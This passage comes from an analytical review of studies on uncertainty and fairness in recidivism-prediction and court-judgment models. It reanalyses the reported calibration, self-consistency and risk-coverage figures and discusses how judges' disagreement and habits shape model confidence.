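| Groups compared | People in the data | Accuracy | Epistemic ratio | Aleatoric ratio |
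|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white | 3,175 and 2,103 | 70% and 68% | 1.55 | 1.46 |
| Under 25 and over 45 | 1,347 and 1,293 | 64% and 75% | 4.35 | 3.36 |
| Women and men | 1,175 and 4,997 | 77% and 68% | 0.50 | 0.78 |

Every ratio is outside the 0.8 to 1.2 range that Kuzucu and colleagues treat as fair. The age gap is the largest, partly because of how they chose the groups. They picked under-25s because the network did worst on them and over-45s because it did best on them overall, and they left the 3,532 people in between out of the ratios.

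The epistemic values Kuzucu and colleagues report are small in absolute terms, at 0.0006 for Black defendants and 0.0004 for white defendants. Each figure sums the variances of both outcomes, so a person's predicted risk typically varies by about 1.7 percentage points for Black defendants and 1.4 for white defendants. When the researchers changed the number of units in the network, the uncertainty estimates changed but the racial groups stayed in the same order.

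In *Uncertainty and Explainability for Equitable Recidivism Prediction*, Del Prete, Mashaallah and Amato (2026) used a transformer, a type of neural network that weighs each input in light of the others. They used Monte Carlo dropout, running each case 200 times with a quarter of the units switched off at random. Across these runs, the predictions had an average standard deviation of 4.61 percentage points for Black defendants and 4.31 for white defendants. The ratio is 1.07, which would count as fair under the rule Kuzucu and colleagues use.

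Del Prete and colleagues also counted highly uncertain predictions, meaning those in the top quarter for uncertainty among all defendants. The gap looks much larger by this measure, with 28.7% of Black defendants and 19.5% of white defendants in that quarter. The two results are compatible because many predictions lie close to the threshold. If the standard deviations in each group followed a bell curve about 1 percentage point wide, a shift of 0.3 points in the average would produce a 9-point difference in the share above the threshold. The researchers give no confidence interval for the measured gap, but it would be hard to attribute to chance if the test set had several hundred people from each group.

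In both studies the models were less certain about the group they predicted more accurately. The transformer's predictions were correct for 67.6% of Black defendants and 62.8% of white defendants. An auditor who assumed that higher uncertainty meant lower accuracy would have been wrong in both cases. Other models of these data are more accurate for a different group. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* reports that a logistic regression model was less accurate for Black and Hispanic people, and concludes that the data are less informative about them.

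Del Prete and colleagues found that uncertainty was associated with errors, especially false positives among Black defendants. They suggest that a lack of representative evidence often causes these false positives. A simpler possible explanation is that predictions near 50% are more often wrong and also shift more when a model changes slightly, so uncertainty and error would rise together even with plenty of data.

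### Whether the models had too few cases

Both teams suggest a shortage of data as one explanation, but group size alone does not support this, because the data include more Black defendants (3,175) than white defendants (2,103). If epistemic variance were inversely proportional to the number of cases, it would be 0.66 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, but Kuzucu and colleagues found that it was 1.55 times as high.

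The other comparisons fit no better. The two age groups are almost the same size, so the ratio of their uncertainties should be about 0.96, but it was 4.35. The data include more than four times as many men as women, which should make the network less certain about women, but it was twice as uncertain about men.

Kuzucu and colleagues recognise that the number of people does not explain the pattern, and point to class imbalance instead. A group has this problem when one outcome is much rarer than the other, which leaves the model few examples of the rare outcome. They state that it affects Black defendants and men and that more data could remedy it. Their own counts contradict this:

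| Group | New arrest | No new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 52% | 48% |
| White | 39% | 61% |
| Men | 48% | 52% |
| Women | 35% | 65% |

The outcomes are almost evenly balanced for Black defendants and men, the groups with more uncertainty, and less balanced for white defendants and women.

The scale effect, which makes predictions near 50% look less stable, better explains much of the racial gap in epistemic uncertainty. An auditor can roughly correct for it by dividing the epistemic ratio by the aleatoric ratio, which approximates a comparison of mutual information. For Black and white defendants this gives 1.55 / 1.46 = 1.06, so the gap almost disappears. The ratio for the age groups falls from 4.35 to 1.29, while the ratio for women and men rises only from 0.50 to 0.64. The correction is approximate because it uses group averages instead of each person's predictions.

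Del Prete and colleagues attribute the gap to insufficient data on specific sub-populations, but they do not count the people in them. They identify age and juvenile records as the main factors associated with uncertainty. The group totals do not rule out their explanation, because a large group can still include very few people with a particular combination of age and record. The correlation between age and uncertainty was about −0.35, so age accounts for roughly 12% of the variation in uncertainty. If Black defendants in the data are younger on average, age may explain some of the racial gap, and comparing people of the same age would show how much.

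### Overconfidence in the Bayesian network

Kuzucu and colleagues checked the network's calibration for all defendants together but not for each group separately. Their published figures are enough for a partial check of each group's calibration.

Their aleatoric figure is 2p(1 − p), the sum of the two outcomes' variances. The reported average of 0.346 for under-25s confirms this, because a single variance cannot exceed 0.25.

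Now let q be the probability that a model gives to the less likely answer for a person. If the model is calibrated within that person's group, a share q of such predictions will be wrong. Since q is at most 50%, 1 − q is at least 50%, and therefore:

2q(1 − q) ≥ q

Averaging both sides over the group shows that a calibrated model's mean 2p(1 − p) is at least its error rate. If the mean is below the error rate, the model is overconfident on average. Its average confidence is at least 1 minus the mean, and subtracting its accuracy from that figure gives the minimum overconfidence.

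| Group | Error rate | Mean of 2p(1 − p) | Lowest possible average confidence | Minimum overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 0.230 | 77% | 7 points |
| White | 32% | 0.158 | 84% | 16 points |
| Under 25 | 36% | 0.346 | 65% | 1 point |
| Over 45 | 25% | 0.103 | 90% | 15 points |
| Women | 23% | 0.160 | 84% | 7 points |
| Men | 32% | 0.205 | 79% | 11 points |

The network was overconfident about every group, and almost certainly more so about white defendants than about Black defendants. Its average confidence could be at most about 87% for Black defendants and 91% for white defendants, which would occur if it were equally confident about everyone in a group. It was therefore overconfident by 7 to 17 points for Black defendants and 16 to 23 points for white defendants, and these ranges barely overlap. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 16 points, because even with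 only 400 white defendants in the test set, the standard error of their error rate would be about 2.3 points.

The same reasoning limits how much of the aleatoric ratio of 1.46 could be real. For a calibrated model with the same error rates, the mean of 2p(1 − p) would be between 0.30 and 0.42 for Black defendants and between 0.32 and 0.44 for white defendants. The ratio could then range from 0.69 to 1.31, so poor calibration accounts for at least part of the reported gap. A calibrated model might even be less certain about white defendants.

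The network's excess confidence about white defendants may have come from predicting "no arrest" too often. Its error rates imply that it predicted a new arrest for only about 19% of white defendants, although 39% had one. It missed 66% of the white defendants who had a new arrest, compared with 25% of the Black defendants who did. Many of its confident predictions about white defendants were probably "no arrest" predictions, and about a third of all its "no arrest" predictions for this group were wrong. An auditor who investigated only the group with higher uncertainty would not have looked at these mistakes.

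### A study that found no racial difference

Cooper and colleagues measured self-consistency, the chance that two models trained on different samples of the data agree about a person. They trained 101 random forests, each combining the votes of many decision trees, and repeated this for ten divisions of the data into training and test sets. For nearly a quarter of people, the forests split almost evenly between predicting a new arrest and predicting none. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis that includes this research, puts the share at about 20%.

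This instability affected white and non-white defendants almost equally. Cooper and colleagues compared the two groups' self-consistency using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which people's values would have to change for the two distributions to match. Self-consistency runs from about 0.5 to 1, and the distance between the groups was 0.007, compared with 0.127 between men and women in census income data.

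The result also holds for other types of model. The shares of people with a self-consistency below 0.75 were:

| Type of model | Non-white | White |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 53.9% | 53.6% |
| Decision tree | 62.3% | 64.2% |
| Logistic regression | 23.2% | 22.1% |

The choice of model changed the share of unstable predictions far more than race did. Cooper and colleagues compared white defendants with everyone else, while the first two studies compared white defendants with Black defendants. This difference probably matters little, because Black people make up 78% of the non-white defendants in ProPublica's sample.

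The logistic regression models were equally self-consistent for both groups, but they predicted a new arrest for 45% of non-white defendants and 31% of white defendants. The racial gap in false positives looks small in the paper, at 14.7% and 12.6%. However, these figures must be shares of all defendants in each group, rather than only those who were not rearrested, because they and the reported false negative rates add up to the total error.

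The published figures imply rates of new arrest of about 49% for non-white and 39% for white defendants. Dividing by the share of people with no new arrest gives false positive rates of about 29% and 21%. The false negative rates are about 37% and 53%. Combining many models and withholding the least consistent predictions reduced the false positive rates to about 25% and 18%, but the gap between the groups hardly changed.

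Cooper and colleagues conclude that models on most of the standard datasets are close to fair once researchers account for unstable predictions. For COMPAS, that conclusion depends on their unusual way of expressing the error rates. Their finding on self-consistency holds regardless of how the error rates are expressed, and it remains good evidence that resampling the data affects white and non-white defendants about equally.

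### Larger error gaps at higher confidence

In *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, Ni, Han and colleagues (2024) sorted predictions by confidence and measured racial gaps in error rates at each level, rather than comparing average confidence between groups. Their logistic regression model did not receive race as an input, and their version of the data included only Black and white defendants.

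The largest gap between Black and white defendants in any of the four error measures was 13 percentage points when the model's confidence was below 60%, but the gaps were between 35 and 37 points when confidence was above 80%. As confidence rose, the false negative rate (the share of defendants with a new arrest whom the model predicted would not have one) fell from 54% to 39% for white defendants and from 41% to 2% for Black defendants.

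Ni and colleagues suggest that the model learned biased labels and then reproduced them with high confidence. That could be true, but the same pattern can appear when every label is correct. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated for two groups of defendants, A and B, and more people in group B have a high risk. Near 50%, each group has about as many people just above the cut-off as just below it. Further away, most of group A is on the low-risk side and most of group B is on the high-risk side. With 100 people from each group at each level of confidence, the figures might be:

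| Confidence | Group A: labelled low and high risk | Group A: false negative rate | Group B: labelled low and high risk | Group B: false negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55 and 45 | 50% | 45 and 55 | 40% |
| 85% | 80 and 20 | 41% | 40 and 60 | 11% |

At 85% confidence, 15% of the people labelled low risk reoffend. They make up 12 of the 29 reoffenders in group A and 6 of the 57 in group B. The gap in false negative rates grows from 10 to 31 percentage points, although the model is equally well calibrated for both groups and the data contain no errors.

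Ni and colleagues repeated the analysis on census income data, which they do not suspect of the same label bias. The gap in false negative rates again grew with confidence, which further weakens the label-bias explanation. The researchers attribute the differences between the two datasets' results to biased labels in COMPAS, but the datasets also differ in inputs, outcomes and base rates.

Whatever the cause, the result is a reason not to assume that confident predictions are safe. An auditor who reviewed only the uncertain cases would have seen the cases with the smallest racial gaps.

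### Why the answers differ

The four teams started from the same records but measured different quantities, so their results do not directly contradict each other.

| Study | Model | What the researchers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuzucu and colleagues | Bayesian neural network | Average variance | 1.55 (epistemic) and 1.46 (aleatoric) times as high for Black as for white defendants |
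| Del Prete and colleagues | Transformer with dropout | Average standard deviation, and share in the top quarter | 1.07 times as high for Black as for white defendants, and 28.7% against 19.5% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Random forests on resampled data | Agreement on the predicted label | Effectively identical for white and non-white defendants |
| Ni and colleagues | Logistic regression | Error gaps at each level of confidence | At most 13 points below 60% confidence, 35 to 37 points above 80% |

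The results differ partly because the studies use different measures. Kuzucu and colleagues report variances, while Del Prete and colleagues report standard deviations, which are the square roots of variances. Squaring the ratio of 1.07 gives about 1.14, which is still much smaller than 1.55. Self-consistency is affected only by changes in score that cross the cut-off.

The studies also differ in what makes the predictions vary. Cooper and colleagues changed the training data, which directly tests whether predictions depend on who is in the sample. Dropout and Bayesian networks keep the data fixed, and either can make a group look uncertain for reasons unrelated to how many cases it has.

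The Bayesian network predicted a new arrest for about 19% of white defendants, compared with 30% for the transformer and 35% for the random forests. A model that assigns very low risk to more white defendants will also have less uncertainty about them, whether or not those estimates are accurate.

Differences in base rates have an effect in the same direction but are too small to explain the largest gaps. The rates of new arrests for Black and white defendants would alone give an aleatoric ratio of only 1.05. The rest of the 1.46 must come from how the network used the other facts and from its overconfidence. No team applied all of these measures to one model, so it is unclear how much each difference in method contributed.

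They also leave open whether biased arrest records caused any of the gaps. Kuzucu and colleagues hypothesize label bias because the network was more uncertain about Black defendants and men, even though the data include more people from both groups, but they did not test this. Both groups also have arrest rates closest to 50%, so accurate records would produce high uncertainty too. Neither Kuzucu's team nor Ni's compared the recorded arrests with another measure of offending, such as victims' reports.

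## Models that predict court judgments from text

A model that predicts judgments learns from rulings instead of rearrests, so unequal policing does not distort its labels the way it can distort the COMPAS data. Its confidence may still separate right predictions from wrong ones better for some groups than for others. Santosh and Chowdhury (2025) tested this in *Fairness Beyond Performance* using data from four jurisdictions. They found large differences between groups and concluded that neither group size nor change over time explained them. They also concluded that models tend to be overconfident about well-represented groups, but that conclusion relies largely on a measure that increases with group size.

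Other research on judgment models gives two more reasons for caution in interpreting predictive uncertainty. Uncertainty may be high because judges disagree about a case, or low because the model has learned a particular judge's habits.

### The FairLex data and the models

Santosh and Chowdhury used FairLex, the collection for which Chalkidis and colleagues inferred the gender of human rights applicants from pronouns. It has four parts:

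| Source of the cases | What the model predicts | Training and test cases | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Which of ten articles of the Convention the state violated, if any | 9,000 and 1,000 | Applicant's age and gender, defendant state |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court | Whether the court approved or dismissed the request | 59,700 and 17,400 | Language, area of law, region |
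| Chinese criminal courts | Length of the prison sentence, in six bands | 80,000 and 12,000 | Defendant's gender, region |
| US Supreme Court | Which of 14 topics the case concerns | 7,400 and 931 | Type of respondent, liberal or conservative decision |

The US task is to predict a case's topic, so a model trained for it is not a legal outcome model. In all four parts, the test cases are more recent than the training cases. The human rights training cases date from 2001 to 2016, and the test cases from 2017 to 2019.

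The models are small versions of BERT with six layers. Each one reads the paragraphs of a case separately, combines them and gives a probability for every possible answer. Santosh and Chowdhury took the highest probability as the model's confidence. They trained each version five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

### Selective prediction and its measures

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence exceeds a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of cases it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and usually raises risk.

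Suppose a model is tested on five cases, sorted from its most to its least confident prediction. Each row gives the coverage and risk if the model answers that row's case and all those above it.

| Confidence | Prediction | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 90% | Wrong | 40% | 50% |
| 80% | Right | 60% | 33% |
| 70% | Right | 80% | 25% |
| 60% | Wrong | 100% | 40% |

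Plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. The area under it is roughly the average of the risks, and a lower area is better. Here the average is 29.7%. If the two mistakes had been the two least confident predictions, the risks would have been 0%, 0%, 0%, 25% and 40%, averaging 13%.

The refinement score considers only the order of the predictions. It takes every pair of one right and one wrong prediction and counts how often the wrong one has the higher confidence. With n cases, of which c are right:

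Refinement = reversed pairs / (c(n − c))

The example has 3 × 2 = 6 such pairs. The mistake at 90% ranks above two right answers and the mistake at 60% ranks above none, so the score is 2/6 = 0.33. A score of 0 means the order is perfect, and random confidence would give 0.5.

The area also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. It will usually be larger for a group with more mistaken predictions, even if the model's confidence scores separate mistakes from correct predictions equally well across groups.

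Both measures depend on the order of the confidences, not their average. If every confidence in the example were five points lower, the area and refinement would stay the same. According to the documentation of TorchUncertainty, a software library, the area uses the rank of the predictions rather than their values, unlike calibration. The study therefore does not directly test the proposal in BayesJudge, because it does not report whether the models were less confident about one group than another. It also cannot establish overconfidence in the usual sense of stated confidence being higher than accuracy.

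### Results by group

These results are for models further trained on unlabelled legal text from the same courts. F1 and refinement are on a scale of 0 to 100. Higher is better for F1, and lower is better for refinement and area.

| Group | Share of training cases | F1 | Refinement | Reported area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **European Court of Human Rights** | | | | |
| Aged 35 or under | 14% | 42.9 | 25.9 | 1.67 |
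| Aged 36 to 65 | 68% | 51.0 | 9.0 | 6.99 |
| Over 65 | 18% | 49.1 | 20.7 | 1.33 |
| Men | 77% | 48.2 | 10.4 | 7.53 |
| Women | 23% | 45.1 | 12.5 | 1.41 |
| Central and Eastern European states | 80% | 50.3 | 10.3 | 13.44 |
| Other states | 20% | 43.8 | 27.6 | 1.88 |
| **Swiss Federal Supreme Court** | | | | |
| German | 60% | 68.8 | 20.9 | 646.6 |
| French | 35% | 71.4 | 25.0 | 485.5 |
| Italian | 5% | 64.1 | 18.5 | 40.8 |
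| Public law | 31% | 56.5 | 33.3 | 741.7 |
| Penal law | 25% | 82.1 | 20.2 | 212.6 |
| **Chinese criminal courts** | | | | |
| Men | 92% | 59.1 | 31.4 | 1,886.9 |
| Women | 8% | 59.6 | 30.0 | 151.2 |

The table leaves out civil and social law because the figures for them appear to be swapped between the two publications. Chalkidis and colleagues report that civil law makes up 24% of the training cases and social law 20%, while Santosh and Chowdhury report the reverse.

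At the human rights court, refinement differed sharply by applicants' age. Among pairs of applicants aged 36 to 65 where the model was right about one and wrong about the other, it was more confident in the wrong prediction 9% of the time. For applicants aged 35 or under, this happened 26% of the time. A lawyer who relied on high confidence would be misled more often about younger applicants.

Some of these groups are small. If the test cases have the same mix as the training cases, they include about 100 applicants aged 35 or under and 140 women. Chalkidis and colleagues reported a higher F1 score for women (60.6) than for men (54.4), whereas Santosh and Chowdhury found a lower score for women. A three-point gap that changes direction when another team trains a similar model is weak evidence of bias. The studies also differ on the gap between the two groups of states, which was 21.5 points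 in the earlier study and 6.5 in the later one.

The figures also depend on how the researchers measured confidence. In *The Craft of Selective Prediction*, an earlier study of human rights cases, Santosh, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) compared the model's own probability with three measures based on Monte Carlo dropout. For one version of Legal-BERT, refinement improved from 14.8 to 7.7 when they used mutual information from ten dropout runs. With plain probabilities, the large version of LexLM ranked its mistakes less well than the smaller one (18.6 against 13.1), but with mutual information it ranked them better (7.8 against 8.8). The 2025 study used only plain probabilities, so its group gaps might look different with another measure.

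Further training on legal text also changed the gaps. Without it, the Chinese model's F1 score was 53.6 for men and 51.0 for women. With it, both scores rose to between 59 and 60 and the gap disappeared. The labelled cases were the same both times, so an auditor would have been wrong to blame the first gap on errors in the court records.

Santosh and Chowdhury conclude that this training consistently improves performance and reliability. In their results, however, refinement worsened for the youngest human rights applicants, from 23.1 to 25.9, and for the oldest, from 17.9 to 20.7.

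### What group size and change over time explain

Santosh and Chowdhury compared each group's results with its share of the training cases. They also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure drift, the change in the mix of outcomes between the training and test periods. They conclude that size and drift partly explain the gaps in F1 but not the gaps in reliability, even though a shortage of cases is the most natural explanation for unreliable confidence and the fault in the data that uncertainty should detect best.

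Group size and drift do not fully explain the differences in F1 between groups. Chalkidis and colleagues examined ten ways of dividing the cases into groups, and the smallest group had the lowest F1 in only four of them. They also found no general link between drift and poor performance.

Swiss public law has more training cases than any other area of law and almost no drift, yet it has the lowest F1 score and the worst refinement of the four areas. Both papers suggest that penal cases are easier to predict because Swiss courts decide them more consistently, with fewer unusual judgments. If that is right, the uncertainty in public law predictions is mostly aleatoric, and collecting more cases would do little to reduce it.

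Italian cases make up 5% of the training data and have the lowest F1 score of the three languages, but they have the best refinement, which also contradicts the idea that a model's confidence is unreliable for small groups. Comparing results by language can hide differences between areas of law. In the earlier study, the F1 score for penal cases was 82.4 in French and 69.4 in Italian, a gap of 13 points, while the gap for public law cases was about one point.

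The conclusion that group size does not explain reliability is less certain for the two smaller datasets. At the human rights court, refinement was worse for smaller groups whether the researchers divided applicants by age, gender or state. At the US Supreme Court, refinement also worsened as the four respondent groups got smaller, from 16.3 for the largest to 26.0 for the smallest. The Swiss and Chinese results show no such pattern.

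This may be because the number of cases in a group matters more than the group's share of all cases. The smallest age group at the human rights court had 868 training cases, and the smallest US group had 140. Women were only 8% of the Chinese defendants but still accounted for 6,048 cases. Size is therefore still a reasonable explanation when a group has a few hundred cases, but a weaker one when it has several thousand.

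The model's confidence was least reliable in the best-represented area of Swiss law and most reliable in the least-represented language. An auditor therefore cannot treat unreliable confidence as a sign of faulty data, or reliable confidence as a sign of sound data. The study also did not measure label bias, so it cannot show whether wrong or unjust outcomes caused any of the gaps.

### The reported area grows with the size of the group

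Santosh and Chowdhury report an area of 1,886.9 for Chinese men and 151.2 for Chinese women. They interpret the difference as a sign that confidence is poorly calibrated for men, even though F1 and refinement are almost the same for both groups.

An average risk cannot exceed 100%, so these figures are not averages. They are consistent with adding up the risks at every level of coverage without dividing by the number of cases. In the five-case example, this gives 1.48 instead of 0.297. With this method, doubling the number of cases would roughly double the area, even if the model's confidence were equally reliable.

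Almost the entire gap arises because there are far more male defendants than female defendants. The training data include 73,952 men and 6,048 women, a ratio of 12.2, which is close to the ratio of the areas, 12.5. If the 12,000 test cases have the same mix, the average risk is about 17.0% for men and 16.7% for women.

The totals also suggest that the areas are sums rather than averages. The areas for Chinese men and women add up to 2,038, and those for the seven Chinese regions add up to 2,125. Sums over the same 12,000 cases should give similar totals however the researchers divide the cases. If the areas were averages, the total for seven regions would be about three and a half times the total for two genders.

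For the human rights court, the areas for the two groups of states add up to 15.3, while those for men and women add up to 8.9. This is probably because the gender comparison leaves out applicants of unknown gender, who make up 37% of the training cases.

Neither the paper nor its appendix describes dividing the area under the risk-coverage curve by the size of the group, and the paper does not link to its code. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) defines this area for a whole population as an expected value, which would not grow with the number of test cases.

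The 2024 study also seems to have used sums. It reported an area of 19.79 for one BERT model, although, judging by the model's other scores, only about 7% of its predictions were wrong. Summing did not distort the comparison between models because they were all tested on the same 1,000 cases, but it is misleading when the groups being compared differ in size.

Dividing the ratio of the areas by the ratio of the training cases gives a rough correction:

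| Groups compared | Ratio of areas | Ratio of training cases | Ratio of areas per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese men and women | 12.5 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| Applicants aged 36 to 65, and 35 or under | 4.2 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| Male and female applicants | 5.3 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Central and Eastern European states, and other states | 7.1 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Swiss cases in German and Italian | 15.8 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
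| Swiss public law and penal law | 3.5 | 1.3 | 2.7 |

The correction assumes that each group's share is the same in the test data as in the training data, but the test cases are more recent, so the shares may differ.

When the area is measured per case, the gap between Chinese men and women disappears and the gap between the age groups reverses. Santosh and Chowdhury point to applicants aged 36 to 65 as a well-represented group with overconfident predictions, but the youngest applicants, who are the smallest group, have a higher area per case. This is consistent with the worse refinement of predictions for the youngest group.

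The larger group still has the larger area per case in the other comparisons. This is weak evidence of misplaced confidence at the human rights court, where refinement is better for men and for cases against Central and Eastern European states. The area may be larger for these groups because the model makes more mistakes about them in total. For example, if the Court finds fewer violations by the other states, a model can avoid most mistakes in their cases by predicting no violation, but it will miss many real violations and get a low F1 score.

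Only the comparison of public and penal law gives a clear result on every measure. Public law has a lower F1 score, worse refinement and a larger area per case. The general claim that models make overconfident predictions about well-represented groups no longer holds after the correction. The results still support a narrower finding that reliability can differ between groups with similar F1 scores, such as the German and French cases, or be better for the group with the lower F1 score, as with the Italian cases.

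Even after dividing by group size, a single mistake can strongly affect the area. A mistake on the most confident prediction raises the risk at every level of coverage, especially when the model answers few cases. With 143 women in the test data, one such mistake on a yes-or-no question would add 3.9 percentage points to the average risk. If the researchers averaged over the ten articles, as their 2024 study did over 14, one mistake on one article would add about 0.4 points. The estimated average for women is about 1%, so a few cases could change the comparison.

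*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) lists five requirements for measures of this type and argues that earlier measures fail to meet them. It proposes dividing the number of mistakes on answered cases by the total number of cases, including those the model declined to answer. Under this measure, the mistake that added 3.9 points would add 0.7.

A simpler measure is the share of each group's cases that the model can answer at the accuracy users need. In the five-case example, a model that must be right at least 75% of the time can answer four cases, a coverage of 80%. Saka uses a measure of this kind, the Selective Accuracy Constraint, alongside the risk-coverage curve. This measure does not grow with the size of the group, and a court or lawyer can use it to see whether the model is less useful for some people.

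### Uncertainty when judges disagree

The labels used to train a judgment model show only which side won. At the European Court of Human Rights, seven judges usually decide a case by majority vote, so a 4–3 decision and a 7–0 decision can have the same label. If judges disagree more often about one group's cases, a good model's predictions for that group should be less certain, even when the records contain no mistakes.

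In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes for about 11,000 cases. Applicants often allege violations of several articles, and the judges vote on each one, so there were 17,604 votes. About 7% were split. In around 60% of the split votes by seven judges, only one judge dissented.

The researchers trained a version of Legal-BERT on the facts and the list of alleged violations, then compared its results on unanimous and split votes.

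| | Unanimous votes | Split votes |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the test data | 1,463 | 112 |
| F1 | 69.3 | 53.7 |
| Calibration error | 23.3 points | 29.9 points |

The model performed worse on cases that divided the judges. Xu and colleagues also measured how much the facts helped by comparing the probability the model gave to the actual outcome with the probability from a model without the facts. An increase from 50% to 80%, for example, is a gain of log₂(0.8/0.5) = 0.68 bits. On average, the facts improved predictions by 0.77 bits for unanimous votes but made them slightly worse for split votes, with a loss of 0.12 bits.

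However, the model's confidence did not properly reflect the difficulty of cases. In split cases, its predicted probability of a violation differed from the share of judges who voted for one by an average of 41 percentage points. Training the model on vote shares instead of the final outcome barely changed this gap.

Temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a constant, reduced the calibration error to 3.0 points for unanimous votes and 8.0 for split votes. In one model, the constant was 5.5, which turns a probability of 99% into about 70%. This correction makes the model less certain about every case, including unanimous ones.

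The model also failed to track how divided the judges were. Among the split votes, the correlation between the amount of disagreement and the usefulness of the facts was −0.07, indistinguishable from zero. This is a weak test because most of the split votes had a single dissenter, so the amount of disagreement varied little.

Disagreement among judges matters for an audit if it is more common for some groups. Xu and colleagues measured it with the entropy of the votes. Entropy was slightly higher in cases against states with high democracy scores (0.51) than in cases against other states (0.48), a statistically significant difference. In cases under Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment, it was 0.62 when the applicant was vulnerable and 0.50 otherwise. The paper reports a p-value of 0.006 for this second difference, but the t-value printed beside it, −1.89, corresponds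 to a p-value of about 0.06, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value suggests.

If the pattern for vulnerable applicants is real, a well-calibrated model would be less confident about their cases because the law in those cases is less settled. An auditor can check for this by comparing the groups again using only cases decided unanimously. If the confidence gap disappears, disagreement among judges explains it better than missing or incorrect records do.

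Split votes are too rare to explain most of the model's difficulty. Excluding cases with split votes raised its F1 score only from 68.0 to 69.3. A unanimous case may still have been hard, because another panel might have reached the opposite result.

### Confidence learned from judges' habits

In many courts, a single judge or a small panel decides each case, and no published vote shows disagreement. Two judges may treat similar cases differently even if each is highly predictable. A model that can identify the judge will then be confident for a reason unrelated to the parties' circumstances.

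Zambrano studied rulings on child custody, an area where French law gives judges wide discretion, and found that models trained on one judge's decisions could outperform a model trained on many judges' decisions. When parents separate, the French Civil Code lets a judge place a child with the mother, with the father or with each in turn. It lists factors to consider, such as the child's wishes and violence between the parents, but does not rank them. In the rulings Zambrano studied, 67% of the children went to live with their mother, 22% with their father and 10% with both.

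The share of rulings that placed the child with the mother varied between courts, at 73% in Paris and 63% in Caen. The difference could come from the judges, the families or both.

Zambrano interprets the success of the single-judge models as evidence that the judge's identity affects outcomes. The models' poor performance on other judges' cases supports this interpretation. The size of their advantage over the general model is less certain, because the highest score comes from the best of many single-judge models. Some of those models would score well by luck, so their average would be a fairer comparison.

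Habits like these can create a confidence gap between groups whose cases are identical. Suppose Judge X places children with their mother in 90% of cases and Judge Y does so in 50%. Judge X hears 80% of the cases from group A and 20% of those from group B, perhaps because the groups live in different districts, and Judge Y hears the rest. A model that knows the judge's name will have an average confidence of:

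Group A: 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Group B: 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50% = 58%

The gap is 24 points, although every record is correct and both judges treat the two groups alike. The auditor would find no gap within either judge's cases, so comparing groups one judge at a time is a useful check, much like comparing human rights applicants within unanimous votes.

Comparing people before the same judge can hide unfairness in how cases are assigned. If a court sends one group's cases mainly to its harshest judge, the comparison will hide that disadvantage. Consistently harsh treatment of a group can also make a model more certain in its predictions for that group. An auditor should therefore report the gap both with and without adjusting for the judge.

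The data may not name the judge. Zambrano replaced judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French privacy law. An auditor can still use the pseudonyms to group decisions by judge. If a dataset has no judge identifiers, a model may still infer the judge from the name of the court or the style of the text.

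## Large language models that predict or decide cases

General large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can predict or decide a case without training on a particular court's records. A user pastes in the facts and asks for a ruling. Reliable measures of confidence are harder to get from these models, because the common methods often give high values for wrong answers. Research on their biases also shows that they can be highly confident in an answer that follows a stereotype. The proposal in BayesJudge, which treats low confidence as the warning sign, could miss such answers.

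### Probabilities of the answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. If the prompt offers "A: violation" and "B: no violation", an auditor can read the probabilities of "A" and "B" at the point where the model answers. If these are 60% and 20%, with the rest spread over other tokens, dividing each by their sum gives 75% and 25%, so the model's confidence in its answer, "violation", is 75%.

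Measuring uncertainty from the probability a model assigns to its answer takes only one run, but some providers do not release these probabilities. The method also works poorly for models that write out their reasoning first. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model states it, so the probability will be close to 100%.

The training that turns a raw language model into a chatbot can distort these probabilities too. *BAS* (2026) cites earlier research in which training on instructions and human feedback worsened calibration on multiple-choice questions.

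In *Commit or Abstain?*, Demir (2026) measured calibration on a legal task. Each question quotes a US court opinion that cites an earlier case, and the model must choose what the earlier case decided. Demir added the option "none of these" and removed the correct answer from 1,670 of the 5,314 questions. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, was right 43.6% of the time. Its calibration error, the average gap between its probabilities and the observed frequencies, was 50.4 percentage points. If it was overconfident at every level, its average confidence was about 94%. After training on 10,000 similar questions with correct answers, its accuracy rose to 74.9% and its calibration error fell to 2.3 points.

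The wording of a prompt also affects the model's confidence. In *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, Liu, Wang and He (2025) asked GPT-4o questions about images, then averaged its probabilities over ten versions of each question with different phrasing, answer order or labels. With a single version, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one 73% of the time on one dataset and 58% on another. Averaging raised these figures to 78% and 65%. Using a single version distorted confidence most when the model was least sure, and tended to make the model look too confident. If the same is true of legal questions, a single version will inflate confidence most for the group with the hardest cases and hide part of the difference in uncertainty between groups.

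Calibration can also differ by gender, in either direction. In *The Confidence Trap*, Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026) tested six open models on sentences about people in various occupations. On one dataset, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 5 points when it preferred a male pronoun and 16 points when it preferred a female one. On another, the errors were 26 points for male pronouns and 12 for female ones. The tests counted a pronoun as correct if human annotators considered it stereotypical, so good calibration here means that a model's probabilities match human stereotypes, which is not evidence of fairness.

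### Agreement across repeated answers

An auditor can instead run the same question through the model many times and count how often each answer appears. If 15 of 20 runs return "violation", the model's confidence is 75%. This works with any chatbot, including one that generates reasoning before its answer.

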